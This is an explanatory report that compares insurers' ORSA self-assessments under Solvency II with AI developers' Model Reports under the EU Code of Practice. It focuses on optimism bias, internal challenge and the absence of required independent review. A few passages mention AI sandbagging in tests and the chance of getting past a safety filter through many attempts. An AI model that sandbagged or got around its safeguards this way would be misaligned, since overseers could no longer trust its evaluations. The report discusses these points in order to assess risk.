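# Insurers' Internal Challenge of ORSAs and Independent External Evaluation under the EU AI Code of Practice

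## What do an ORSA and an AI model report assess, and where can optimism enter?

An own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) is an insurer's own judgement of the risks it faces and the capital it needs to withstand them. Every insurer under Solvency II, the European Union's prudential law for insurance, makes one at least once a year. A Safety and Security Model Report is a newer document in which the developer of a highly capable general-purpose AI model explains to the European Commission why the model's large-scale dangers are acceptable. Developers commit to writing these reports when they sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary text the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

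Both documents are self-assessments, and the firms that write them have reasons to want a good result. EU law relies chiefly on the insurer's own board and four key functions (risk management, compliance, actuarial and internal audit) to challenge the ORSA. No third party has to review it, though the supervisor receives the results. Signatories of the Code commit, with exceptions, to also have independent external evaluators test the model.

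### The insurer's document

Article 45 of the Solvency II directive, reproduced in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, sets out what an ORSA must cover. (EIOPA, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, coordinates the national supervisors.) The insurer assesses its overall solvency needs, given its risk profile, approved risk limits and business strategy. It also assesses whether it will comply at all times with the capital rules and with the rules on technical provisions, the sums it sets aside for future claims. Finally, it assesses how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind the solvency capital requirement (SCR), the regulatory capital it must hold. Insurers calculate the SCR with a standard formula or an internal model approved by the supervisor. The SCR is meant to cover a loss so large that it should occur in only one year out of 200.

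Unlike the SCR, which covers a single year, an ORSA covers the whole business planning period and includes risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation. The guidelines in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) let the insurer choose reasonable methods, assumptions and parameters for its projections. The Dutch central bank (DNB) tells insurers in *Solvency II* (2023) that the ORSA has no set format either. In the usual favourable case, the insurer concludes that its own funds, the capital it has available to absorb losses, will be enough to support its plans even in the bad scenarios it has tested.

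Staff from across the company supply the analysis for the ORSA. The board, which Solvency II calls the administrative, management or supervisory body, must steer the work, challenge the results and approve them before they go to the relevant staff. EIOPA expects a record detailed enough for a qualified third party to evaluate the assessment, but the insurer does not have to hire one. After a large change, such as a new line of business or a portfolio transfer, the insurer must carry out a new ORSA without delay.

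Some of this will change on 30 January 2027, the date given for the revised rules in Hadjistyllis's *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (2026). The amending directive on EUR-Lex explicitly requires an ORSA every year, though small and non-complex insurers and some captives (insurers that cover their own corporate group) may do one every two years. Insurers with material exposure to climate change will have to analyse at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below two degrees and one with warming well above it; small and non-complex firms are exempt. EIOPA's *Consultation on the shortening of additional Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), which covers the ORSA among other subjects, proposes deleting some of EIOPA's guidance, partly on the ground that good practice is already established. Hadjistyllis, summarising the response of Europe's actuarial association,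 replies that practice may be consistent precisely because the guidelines exist.

### The AI developer's document

The Code (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) concerns general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act, the binding law behind the Code, uses that term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses them. The experts who led the drafting had only about five to fifteen developers in mind. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large cyber-attacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

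A signatory first writes a standing framework that defines risk tiers and explains how it will decide which risks are acceptable. For each model, it then identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the outcome with its criteria. If the risks are too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The Model Report documents all this. It centres on a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The signatory also attaches its test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that others can judge them for themselves.

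Developers send the model report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has an interim version with the central justification. For its most capable models, a developer then sends an update at least every six months, with exceptions, and sooner if the justification weakens. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the Code because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions.

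An ORSA covers a whole company, while a Model Report normally covers one model. If an insurer misjudges its risks, its own funds absorb the losses first, and policyholders suffer once those funds run out. Most of the harm from a systemic risk that an AI developer misjudges falls on people who have no dealings with the developer.

### Where favourable errors come from

Optimism bias is a systematic tendency to judge one's own risks or prospects more favourably than the evidence supports. A firm that is too pessimistic as often as it is too optimistic makes poor forecasts but does not have this bias. The bias can come from honest misjudgement, from a stake in the result, or from a lack of skill or imagination, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

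*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) explains how honest optimism arises. Planners tend to take an "inside view", forecasting from the details of the plan and imagining the steps by which it succeeds. An "outside view" starts from how similar undertakings have turned out. Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish within 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The team took eight years to finish.

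Self-interest can also make an assessment too optimistic, usually without anyone lying. Many inputs to a risk assessment have a range of defensible values, and a manager whose bonus or launch date depends on the outcome can pick the convenient end of the range every time. The Code lists incentives and independence for risk staff that "encourage an unbiased assessment" as one sign of a healthy risk culture, in the wording reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

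Assessors who lack skill or imagination understate risk more often than they overstate it. They leave out of the total any danger they haven't thought of, and they treat a model as lacking any ability they failed to bring out in testing.

These errors can add up in an ORSA. Suppose an insurer has own funds of €300 million, an SCR of €200 million and annual premiums of €500 million, of which expenses consume 30 percent. Its plan assumes a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of 65 percent. Leaving aside tax, dividends and investment income, it expects to earn €25 million a year and have own funds of €375 million after three years. If the loss ratio is 71 percent instead, it loses €5 million a year and ends with €285 million. The choice of stress scenario can widen the gap. A mild stress that costs €60 million reduces the planned figure to €315 million, over one and a half times the SCR.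 A severe stress that costs €150 million, combined with the higher loss ratio, leaves €135 million, far below the SCR. If management assumes it could raise €80 million of new capital during the crisis, even this projection rises to €215 million, above the SCR.

Each of these assumptions can look reasonable. Underwriters may believe the 65 percent because they take the inside view, focusing on the improvements they have made to their prices. Growth is a subtler case because it raises both expected profit and the capital requirement. The error arises when the plan applies old profit margins to new customers whom the insurer won by charging less. A mild scenario may reflect a wish for a comfortable result, or it may repeat the last crisis because nobody imagined a different one.

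EIOPA's guidelines address several of these weak points. Insurers that count on management actions should consider how they would carry them out under financial stress, and those that plan to raise capital should allow for other insurers trying to raise it at the same time. During the consultation, some respondents complained that requirements such as stress testing went beyond the law. EIOPA answered that an insurer cannot be properly prepared if its scenarios leave out highly unfavourable situations.

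Weak elicitation can make a Model Report understate risk, much as an overly optimistic loss ratio can in an ORSA. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full capabilities, for instance by giving it tools, more computing time or better instructions. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of five. A single-attempt test gives a success rate of 20 percent, but someone who can try ten times has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Signatories therefore commit to match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and to minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model underperforms in a test in a way that hides its abilities. This takes expertise and time. The drafters regard 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but a launch date can create pressure to finish sooner.

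Optimism can also enter through the thresholds. CSET points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and a developer could set its critical tier just above anything its next model is likely to reach. Because it must set the tiers in advance, it cannot easily loosen them just before a release. This helps, but an optimistic reading of the test results or the safeguards can still change the outcome.

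Safeguard results can mislead in the same way as single-attempt tests. If a filter stops 99 percent of harmful requests, a user who tries 200 independent variations still has about an 87 percent chance of getting at least one through. The Code commits signatories to testing safeguards under deliberate attack. They must also add a safety margin for under-elicitation and safeguard failure, but the Code gives no number and requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Like EIOPA's rules, these rules show where their drafters expected firms to be too optimistic, but they are not evidence of how often firms actually are.

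### Three kinds of check

Someone who wants to catch these errors can review the process, challenge the assumptions and conclusions, or measure the thing itself.

A process reviewer checks whether the firm followed its own rules and the law. For the invented insurer, the reviewer would confirm that the ORSA policy called for stress tests, that staff ran them and that the board recorded its discussion. The insurer can pass all of these checks without changing its 65 percent figure.

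Challengers question the substance of an assessment. At an insurer, they might ask why the plan assumes 65 percent when the average of the past five years was 70, or who would buy the new shares in a crisis. At an AI company, they might ask why a high refusal rate in ordinary use should reassure anyone about a determined attacker. Good challengers supply the outside view that planners neglect. But they usually work from the firm's own data and calculations, so they can't easily tell when a test was never run.

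Independent measurement produces a new result instead of reviewing the firm's own. An actuary can re-estimate an insurer's claims liabilities from the underlying files, and an evaluator can run new tests on an AI model. This is the natural remedy when a firm lacks skill, provided that whoever does it has more. But measurement covers only part of what an ORSA or an AI model report concludes. Nobody can yet measure an insurer's profits over the next three years. An AI model already exists when its developer assesses it, so its abilities are unusually open to outside testing, but the chance that somebody will use them for an attack remains a matter of judgement.

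A reviewer who shares the firm's hopes, or depends on it for income, may carry out any of these three checks superficially and find little.

### What a favourable answer is worth

An optimistic ORSA does not reduce the capital an insurer must hold, because Article 45(7) rules out using the ORSA to calculate a capital requirement. As DNB explains, the standard requirement changes only through an approved internal model or a capital add-on, an extra amount that the supervisor imposes. Even if the invented insurer concludes that it is safe with very little capital, it must still hold the required €200 million.

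The ORSA's result still matters to the insurer that writes it. Insurers have to use the ORSA in capital management, business planning and product design, so a comfortable surplus supports dividends and expansion. If an insurer finds that its risks differ significantly from the SCR's assumptions, it also has to consider a response. EIOPA mentions taking less risk or developing an internal model, and both are costly. The same finding may give the supervisor grounds for a capital add-on. SAFE's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Within the Solvency II Framework*, a policy letter from a Frankfurt institute for financial research, describes strong links between the ORSA and the quantitative capital rules.

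An AI developer that has signed the Code may release a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. It makes that judgement itself; the AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it before the launch. If the developer judges the risks unacceptable, it can restrict access, strengthen the safeguards and assess the model again, so the usual result is a delay or a narrower product. Either can mean a large loss for a company that has spent heavily on training and has rivals close behind. The AI Act's duties bind the developer whatever it concludes, but there is no fixed minimum equivalent to the €200 million. On incentives alone, a Model Report therefore deserves more suspicion than an ORSA.

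### How soon an error shows

Insurers learn from their claims how accurate their assumptions were. If the plan assumed a loss ratio of 65 percent and the year closes at 71 percent, the next ORSA starts from the higher figure, and the board can ask what went wrong. Insurers learn more slowly in liability insurance, because claims may take many years to settle.

Yearly claims correct an insurer's optimism about ordinary business but do little to correct its optimism about extreme losses. Suppose an insurer holds enough capital to cover a loss that it estimates has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring in any year. If the estimate is right, the insurer has about a 95 percent chance of going ten years without such a loss. If the true probability is 2 percent, that chance is still about 82 percent. A decade without such a loss is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate was right.

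AI developers face that second problem with almost no history to draw on. According to a recital in the Code, scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of some systemic risks. Errors about what a model can do may come to light soon after release, when many users try things that the testers did not. Errors about the probability of a catastrophe may stay hidden until one happens, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Signatories must monitor models after release and update the report after serious incidents or near misses, which provide some of the experience that insurers get from claims. The safety margin should also account for how accurate similar past assessments were, but for most of these risks there are few outcomes to check them against.

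## Who challenges an ORSA inside the insurer?

Most ORSAs start from the business plan. Underwriters and finance staff forecast premiums, claims and costs. The risk management function turns those forecasts into capital projections and adds stress tests, and the actuarial function gives its view of the claims liabilities. The board then questions and approves the draft. Internal auditors may later examine how the others did their work. Solvency II gives all of these people duties, but EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015) give only the board an express duty to challenge the results.

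### A gap of four points

Take the invented insurer again, this time with a plan to grow. Its own funds of €300 million and SCR of €200 million give it a solvency ratio (own funds divided by the SCR) of 150 percent. It expects both the SCR and its yearly premiums of €500 million to grow by 10 percent a year for three years. The plan assumes a combined ratio, meaning claims and costs as a share of premiums, of 94 percent. Over the past five years the average was 98 percent. Leaving aside tax, dividends and investment income, the two figures lead to these results:

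| | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums (€m) | 500 | 550 | 605 | 666 |
| SCR (€m) | 200 | 220 | 242 | 266 |
| Own funds at a combined ratio of 94% (€m) | 300 | 333 | 369 | 409 |
| Solvency ratio at 94% | 150% | 151% | 153% | 154% |
| Own funds at a combined ratio of 98% (€m) | 300 | 311 | 323 | 336 |
| Solvency ratio at 98% | 150% | 141% | 134% | 126% |

At a combined ratio of 94 percent, the insurer earns €109 million over the three years, slightly more than it needs to keep pace with its rising capital requirement. At 98 percent, it earns €36 million, and growth reduces its solvency ratio to 126 percent. It would need a combined ratio of about 94.5 percent to keep its solvency ratio at 150 percent.

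Even at 98 percent, the insurer makes a profit and holds more capital than the SCR, but it may still fall below the minimum solvency ratio set by its own board. Suppose that minimum is 140 percent. At 94 percent, the insurer finishes with about €37 million more than the minimum requires, which it could pay out as a dividend. At 98 percent, it falls below the minimum in the second year and finishes about €36 million short.

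The five-year average isn't necessarily the better forecast. The underwriters might credit two points of the improvement to higher prices and two to closing a loss-making product. If the cost of claims has risen as fast as prices, only the closure improves the combined ratio, which will be 96 percent. That would leave the insurer at 140 percent, with no margin. A good challenger checks how much of the underwriters' explanation the claims data support.

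### The risk management function

Article 44 of the Solvency II directive requires insurers to have a risk management system and a risk management function that helps run it. The ORSA is part of that system, so the function often coordinates it, with its staff collecting the forecasts, running the projections and writing the report. EIOPA's *Guidelines on system of governance* (2015) also require the function to tell the board about potentially material risks, on its own initiative as well as on request.

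Given these duties, the risk management function should be the first to catch the gap. Its best evidence would be a comparison of past plans with actual results. If the underwriters forecast 94 percent in each of the past five years and the results averaged 98, their latest explanation deserves little trust. The staff could also compare price increases with the rise in claims costs for each product, and check whether new customers pay less than existing ones. They should then run the projection at 98 percent and show the board the result.

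The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2016), which supervises insurers in the United Kingdom, says good ORSA reports include a summary of recent performance and a forecast for three to five years. A director who saw both in one report would be unlikely to miss the change from 98 to 94.

EU insurers must consider how sensitive their projections are to their assumptions, but EIOPA does not prescribe how far to move each one. If the risk staff test the combined ratio one point above and below 94, the final solvency ratios are about 147 and 161 percent. The arithmetic is right and both figures are above the board's limit, but the insurer's own recent experience lies well outside the range tested.

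The risk staff may also find it hard to criticise a document they have spent weeks producing. They have already discussed the inputs with the underwriters, and a late objection would mean reopening assumptions they had accepted. The overlap between producing and checking the work is even greater at an insurer with an internal capital model, because Article 44 makes the risk management function responsible for designing, testing and validating the model.

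EIOPA requires insurers to be able to show that they validate their technical provisions independently of the calculation, but its ORSA guidelines contain no matching rule for the projections in the plan. An insurer can still create this separation by having one group of risk staff assemble the ORSA and another question it, but a small insurer may have only two or three people in its whole risk function.

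### The actuarial function

Actuaries have the skills to question a combined ratio, but their prescribed part in the ORSA is narrow. Guideline 11 of EIOPA's ORSA guidelines requires the actuarial function to advise on whether the insurer will continuously comply with the rules for calculating technical provisions, and to identify the risks that arise from uncertainty in that calculation. Technical provisions mainly concern contracts the insurer has already signed, while the 94 percent combined ratio is a forecast about contracts it hopes to sell.

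The actuarial function's wider tasks under Article 48 of the directive give it other ways to notice the problem. The actuaries have to compare past estimates of claims with the amounts the insurer eventually paid. EIOPA expects them to report material differences to the board, investigate the causes and, where appropriate, propose new assumptions. If the insurer has repeatedly set aside too little for claims, the combined ratios it first reported were too low. The actuaries might then find that even 98 percent is too low.

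The function must also give an opinion on the insurer's underwriting policy, its general approach to choosing and pricing risks. The opinion is its best opportunity to question the plan. EIOPA suggests that the opinion could cover what will most affect the profitability of next year's business, including inflation and changes in volume, and how far profits might vary from the forecast. It notes that actuaries can offer a different perspective from the underwriters.

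This route also has limits. EIOPA says only that the opinion "may include" these subjects, and its suggestion about profitability covers only the year ahead. In the example, the first year ends at 151 percent on the plan and 141 percent on the average, both above the board's limit, so an actuary who corrected only that year would not reveal the breach in the second. An insurer that wants a longer forecast has to ask for it, which it can do because Article 48 also requires the actuarial function to contribute to risk management in general.

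Actuaries may also have helped prepare the plan. Insurers can give the actuarial function extra tasks if they deal with any conflicts of interest. If the same actuaries calculated the new prices, they are partly judging their own work when they give an opinion on next year's profits.

### Internal audit and compliance

Under Article 47, internal audit evaluates the insurer's internal controls and the rest of its system of governance. EIOPA expects auditors to base their work plan on a risk analysis and to cover all significant activities within a reasonable period. They may therefore examine the ORSA process one year and not return to it for several years. No guideline calls for them to review the conclusion of every ORSA.

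An audit could still uncover the weakness that let the 94 percent through. Suppose the insurer's ORSA policy calls for sensitivity tests on all major assumptions, and the auditors find that staff have tested interest rates every year but never the combined ratio. The auditors would report the failure, name the people who should correct it and set a deadline. They would later check whether those people had corrected it, although the board decides which of the auditors' recommendations to adopt.

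Auditors could go further and compare five years of plans with the results. This would help them judge whether the insurer's planning process produces reliable forecasts, which is a fair question about its governance, without taking a position on this year's figure. If they check only that each step took place and someone signed for it, they will learn nothing about the four points.

The compliance function has the least to contribute. It advises on whether the insurer is obeying the law, so it could object if the ORSA left out a required element, but an optimistic forecast with a written justification breaks no obvious rule.

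### The board

Before an ORSA is drafted, the board approves the ORSA policy, which sets out how and how often staff will run stress tests and sensitivity analyses. The board could use this policy to require a projection at the five-year average in every ORSA, whatever the plan assumes. Risk staff would then not have to argue every year about whether to include one.

Once the board receives the draft, Guideline 2 requires it to challenge the results. Under EIOPA's explanatory text, the board should also question how staff have identified and assessed the risks, and whether the assumptions behind the SCR suit the insurer. The board then approves the capital plan, which must include alternatives in case conditions are worse than expected.

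A director could find the gap in the example without being an actuary. She could ask what the insurer forecast in each of the past five years and what it achieved, or which of the claimed improvements already show in the claims data. She could also ask how high the combined ratio could go before the insurer fell below 140 percent. The answer is 96 percent, two points better than the recent average. The board would then know that the dividend depends on an improvement the insurer has not yet achieved.

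Directors have their own biases, however, because they have usually approved the strategy that the ORSA tests, and some may have promised growth to shareholders. In countries where companies have both a management board and a supervisory board, EIOPA says that the board's duties may fall on either, depending on how national law divides responsibilities. If they fall on the management board, the people who must challenge the ORSA include executives who wrote the plan.

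Directors also depend on what others show them. EIOPA expects them to actively request information from senior managers and the key functions, and to challenge it when necessary. If they receive only the 94 percent projection and the one-point sensitivity test, they have to notice for themselves that something is missing.

### What protects the challengers

The law requires the directors and senior managers who run the insurer, and everyone who performs a key function, to be "fit and proper". Fitness covers qualifications, knowledge and experience, while propriety covers integrity, including any relevant criminal or disciplinary record. Under the current guideline, national law determines how long an old offence counts, but the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) points out that the amended directive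 sets the period at ten years.

The insurer first assesses whether the people who run the company or head a key function are suitable, and then notifies the supervisor of who they are. If the supervisor finds someone unsuitable, it can require the insurer to replace them. EIOPA defended these checks during its consultation by saying that weak managers were the most common problem in past insurer failures.

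The fitness test applies to the board as a whole, so individual directors can have large gaps in their knowledge. Together they must understand insurance and financial markets, the insurer's strategy and governance, financial and actuarial analysis, and regulation. One director may supply nearly all the actuarial knowledge. If that director also prepared the forecast as an executive, the others may struggle to challenge it.

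Competent staff still need the freedom to deliver bad news. All four key functions must be operationally independent, meaning that they make the decisions their work requires without interference from other departments, senior managers or the board. They must be able to report directly to the board, and nobody may restrict what they put in their reports. Other departments may comment on a report before it goes to the board, so the underwriters can attach a reply to the risk manager's 126 percent figure, but they cannot make her remove the figure.

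EIOPA also tells boards not to suppress or tone down a key function's findings to match what the board has decided. The board can still reject the advice. It could read the projection at 98 percent, accept the underwriters' explanation and approve the plan unchanged, as long as it leaves the finding as it stands.

The insurer must keep a record of each ORSA, which gives the board a reason to take its task seriously. Under EIOPA's explanatory text, the record should list and justify the assumptions, explain how staff assessed uncertainty in the data, and document the board's challenge. The PRA gives more practical examples of useful evidence: insurers can log the main decisions and note who has to do what afterwards. A useful entry for the invented insurer would state who questioned the 94 percent, what evidence the underwriters offered and what changed as a result, rather than just that the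 board "discussed and challenged the assumptions".

These expectations have less legal force than the directive. Supervisors may decline to follow an EIOPA guideline if they explain why, and the passage about recording the board's challenge is only in the text that accompanies the guidelines. EIOPA has also proposed deleting about 83 of the 294 guidelines, by Hadjistyllis's count, including some on the ORSA and governance.

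In its consultation response, *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), the insurers' federation Insurance Europe notes that deleting a guideline does not remove a duty that remains in the directive or the delegated regulation. It wants the link between the ORSA and strategic decisions to stay clear, and warns that smaller insurers and new entrants get practical help from guidance that others consider obvious. The actuaries' detailed objections mostly concern other subjects, such as internal models and own funds.

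### How the gap could survive

All these people can do their jobs and still leave most of the gap. Suppose the risk manager runs the projection at 98 percent and gets 126. The underwriters object that the average includes a product the insurer has since closed. She accepts the point, keeps 94 percent as the main case and puts her own projection in an appendix. The actuary confirms that the technical provisions comply with the rules. A director finds the appendix and asks about it, and after an hour's discussion the board settles on 95 percent.

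The final solvency ratio is 147 percent, comfortably above the limit. But the board has closed only a quarter of the gap between the plan and the average. It compromised between two opinions when it needed to find out whether claims had really improved. An auditor who reads the record later will probably still be satisfied, because it shows a real debate and a changed assumption.

If the first year then closes at 98 percent, the solvency ratio will be 141 percent. The next ORSA has to start from that lower figure, but the underwriters can call it a bad year and forecast 94 percent again. The insurer can therefore keep forecasting too favourably even though it updates its starting point each year. To break the habit, somebody has to keep the old forecasts and compare them with the results.

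The risk manager may have held back for reasons unrelated to the evidence. She works with the underwriters all year and needs them to answer her questions. Her next promotion may depend on executives who want the plan approved. Even if her bonus doesn't depend on the sales she checks, she gains when the company does well. EIOPA's pay guidance addresses part of this problem. Under it, bonuses that depend on individual performance should reflect good risk management and compliance, among other things, and the heads of the key functions should have a proper say in setting the insurer's pay policy.

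EIOPA also recognises that employees may hold back negative information from their superiors. It says insurers should encourage them to report it and let them bypass the usual reporting lines where necessary. This helps someone who already believes the forecast is wrong, but it does less for a risk manager who has seen the same data and heard the same explanations as the underwriters and has come to share their confidence. The insurer must have its departments pass relevant facts to the key functions, but those facts often arrive with the department's own interpretation. Claims data from other insurers could provide a check that doesn't depend on the underwriters.

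### Combined and outsourced functions

Small insurers often cannot afford a separate team for each function. The rules allow one person or unit to perform more than one function if the insurer can show that this is proportionate to its risks and that its procedures protect operational independence. EIOPA still regards separation as the most effective safeguard. If one person in the example coordinates the ORSA and also heads the actuarial function, their judgement about the 94 percent determines both the risk report and the opinion on underwriting, so the insurer has one fewer chance to catch the error.

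Internal audit has stronger protection because it must examine the other key functions. Article 271 of the delegated regulation, the detailed rules under the directive, lets the same people carry out internal audit and another key function only in exceptional cases. The insurer must not have large or complex risks, must deal with the conflict of interest so that no doubts remain about the auditors' objectivity, and must be able to show that separate staff would raise its administrative costs unreasonably. EIOPA has in mind companies that sell standard products on a limited scale and hold no complex investments, which would probably rule out an insurer with €500 million in premiums. No insurer may combine internal audit with an operational task such as underwriting.

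An insurer can also outsource a key function to another company in its group or to an outside firm, so the internal challenge may come from a consultant. The insurer remains fully responsible and must appoint someone within the company to oversee the work. That person needs to know enough to challenge the consultant's performance and results, but doesn't need to know as much as the consultant. The consultancy's staff must also be fit and proper, but the insurer may draw on the consultancy's own assessment.

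An outside actuary who works for several insurers may know how often plans like this one succeed, and so can supply the outside view that the underwriters lack. She also has no promotion at stake. But the insurer chose her, pays her and decides whether to renew her contract, so she may be as reluctant as an employee to call the plan unrealistic. Her contract also limits what she examines. If it covers only the tasks prescribed for the actuarial function, she can fulfil it without testing the combined ratio over all three years.

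## Does anyone outside the insurer check the ORSA?

An insurer may hire an outside actuary to question its ORSA, but no EU rule obliges it to. The board can approve the assessment without the supervisor's consent or an opinion from an auditor, actuary or consultant. The supervisor receives the results and may question them, demand more work and, in some cases, raise the capital requirement.

Early drafts of the European guidance would have required something more.

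### The review that disappeared

In May 2008 CEIOPS, the committee of supervisors that preceded EIOPA, published an issues paper on the ORSA. *The Solvency II ORSA Process* (Lavelle, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2010) summarised it for Irish actuaries. The last of the five principles CEIOPS proposed would have required insurers to have their ORSA independently assessed. The board was to make sure that each part of the process was regularly assessed by people who had not been responsible for that part. They would report their conclusions to the board so that it could act on them.

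CEIOPS would have let the reviewer come from inside or outside the insurer. An internal auditor, an external auditor or anyone else with the right skills could do the review, as long as they had not done the work being reviewed. At the invented insurer, a member of the risk staff who had not worked on the three-year projection could have reviewed it. The rule would still have required the reviewer to be separate from the work, which EIOPA's current ORSA guidelines leave up to the insurer.

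The requirement apparently survived until December 2010, when the supervisors circulated a draft to a few industry and professional bodies. It was gone by November 2011, as the actuarial consultancy Milliman noted in a summary for its clients, *EIOPA Consultation Paper on the Proposal for Guidelines on ORSA* (2011). Guideline 5 in EIOPA's *Proposal for Guidelines on Own Risk and Solvency Assessment* (2011) repeats the 2008 principle word for word but omits the final phrase, "as well as independently assessed".

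### Why EIOPA dropped it

The 2011 proposal gives no reason. Its impact assessment discusses whether to issue ORSA guidelines at all, how much detail to require in an insurer's ORSA policy, whether to supply a sample report, and when insurers must quantify deviations from the SCR's assumptions, but not independent review.

EIOPA explained its decision the following July in a reply to the accounting firm Deloitte, published in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 11/008* (2012). Deloitte had agreed that a separate review was unnecessary, provided that a review of risk management covered the ORSA at least once a year. EIOPA replied that internal audit and the regular review of the insurer's governance would cover the ORSA anyway. It had deleted the separate review so that insurers would not think they needed an additional one.

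The blog post *ORSA and Independent Review* (2014) instead says that the industry complained about the guideline and successfully lobbied to have it removed. The blogger could not find the 2010 draft, relied on a slide from the summer of 2011, and cites no letter or comment in which an insurer asked for the deletion.

The other evidence is circumstantial. Of the six bodies that saw the December 2010 draft, four represented insurers or their senior executives. The other two represented actuaries and accountants, who might have earned fees from such reviews. According to EIOPA's summary, the six wanted the ORSA to remain a self-assessment that left room for each insurer's own approach. That would fit an objection to compulsory review, but the summary doesn't mention such an objection.

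EIOPA's explanation also has some support, since it does seem to have been removing duplicates. It cut the draft from 29 guidelines to 24, and according to Milliman the deletions mostly concerned how supervisors should review ORSAs, which EIOPA planned to cover elsewhere. It also dropped a requirement that directors know enough about risk and capital, but a similar one remained in the more detailed rules. Both accounts could be true, because insurers that dislike a rule have good reason to argue that it is a duplicate.

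The deleted requirement did more than duplicate the governance review, because the 2008 proposal would have made the ORSA itself a fixed subject of review. Article 41 of the directive requires a regular internal review of governance, but the board decides how often it takes place and what it covers. EIOPA's reply to Deloitte calls this review "independent", and the blogger suspected that EIOPA had typed the wrong word. The blogger concluded that insurers need not have their ORSA process reviewed every year, externally or independently. Internal auditors should report to the board in writing at least once a year, according to the Society of Actuaries in Ireland (2016), but that report can be about other things. Insurers could have carried out the deleted check with their own staff.

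### Why insurers wanted to keep the assessment their own

Insurers argued openly in the 2011–12 consultation that the ORSA belonged to them, whether or not they also lobbied against the review. A British association of mutual insurers stressed the word "own" and said that the work should be in proportion to the size of its members, most of which were small. The CEA, the European insurers' federation now called Insurance Europe, argued at greater length in its *Comments Template on CP8* that the ORSA was a management tool, and warned that mixing it with regulatory requirements would make it less useful for planning. It also feared that a detailed policy written in advance could tie an insurer to a method that later turned out to give a poor view of its risks.

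There is a good case for this, because a board needs a document in which managers can write frankly that a product is failing or that an expansion may not work. If managers expect an outsider to grade it, they may choose conventional methods and leave out their doubts. EIOPA accepted part of this argument when it refused to publish a sample report because it feared that insurers would fit their assessments to it.

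An outside review would also be a large job. The CRO Forum's *Comments Template on CP8*, the response from a group of insurers' chief risk officers, described the ORSA as an umbrella over several internal processes, such as monitoring risk limits and allocating capital, which an insurer may document separately. A reviewer would therefore have to check several documents and calculations.

These arguments justify letting insurers choose their own methods, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping outsiders from looking at the results. The invented insurer may know best how to model its own business, but an outsider can still ask why its forecast is so much better than its record. The directive already requires insurers to send the results to the supervisor, so managers have an outside reader to worry about with or without independent review.

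Respondents found it burdensome to work out their overall solvency needs separately for each year of the business plan, so EIOPA dropped that requirement in favour of a broader view over several years. It still expected insurers to estimate their future SCR.

The CEA wanted to delete the requirement that an insurer's records be detailed enough for a third party to evaluate the assessment, because of the cost. EIOPA kept the requirement. It replied that getting the ORSA right was important enough for someone to assess it regularly, so it did not consider the cost unnecessary. The Financial Reporting Council, a British regulator, asked how expert this third party would be. EIOPA said the third party would probably be an internal auditor, an external auditor or the supervisor, and that it did not intend to establish an external review.

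### What the supervisor sees

Article 306 of the delegated regulation requires the ORSA supervisory report to give the results and the insurer's conclusions, the methods and main assumptions, and a comparison of the insurer's own estimate of its capital needs with its SCR and its own funds. The report must also describe any measurable risks that the SCR calculation misses, with figures if the difference is significant. The insurer must submit the report to its supervisor within two weeks of concluding the assessment.

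The report to the supervisor is much shorter than the insurer's full record, which EIOPA considered too long and unfocused for this purpose, with all its inputs and outputs. The supervisory report can be a self-contained part of the internal report if it contains what the supervisor needs.

Suppose the hypothetical insurer's board chose a combined ratio of 95 percent and the risk manager's projection of 98 percent is in an appendix. The supervisor should see the 95 percent among the main assumptions, along with the resulting solvency ratio of 147 percent. It may never see the appendix, where the solvency ratio falls to 126 percent. The supervisor can ask for the full record, but someone first has to suspect that it contains something worth reading.

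An alert analyst at the supervisor might well suspect it. Insurers also report their premiums, claims and expenses to the supervisor every year, so she can compare the 95 percent with the past five years' results without asking the insurer. She can also see competitors' plans, which the insurer's own staff and directors can't. If every motor insurer in a country expects to grow faster than the market, some of them must be wrong, and the supervisor is the only reader who can see that.

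Insurers are free to design their own reports, which makes that comparison harder. EIOPA acknowledged this when it decided against a common structure because it judged it more important for insurers to think for themselves. If one insurer reports a combined ratio, another a profit margin and a third only the final capital figure, the analyst has to convert the plans to a common form before she can compare them.

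If its supervisors agree, an insurance group can submit a single ORSA document that covers the parent and its subsidiaries. The CEA wanted this document to replace any reporting to supervisors other than the group's own, but EIOPA let local supervisors require a translation of the part about the insurer they supervise. A weak assumption at a small subsidiary may still be hard to find in a document about the whole group.

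### What the supervisor can do

Article 36 of the directive requires supervisors to review how each insurer governs itself, including its ORSA. They must also evaluate the insurer's ability to assess its risks, and they can order it to correct weaknesses. They decide how often and how deeply to review each insurer based on its size and complexity, and they do not have to issue an opinion on every ORSA.

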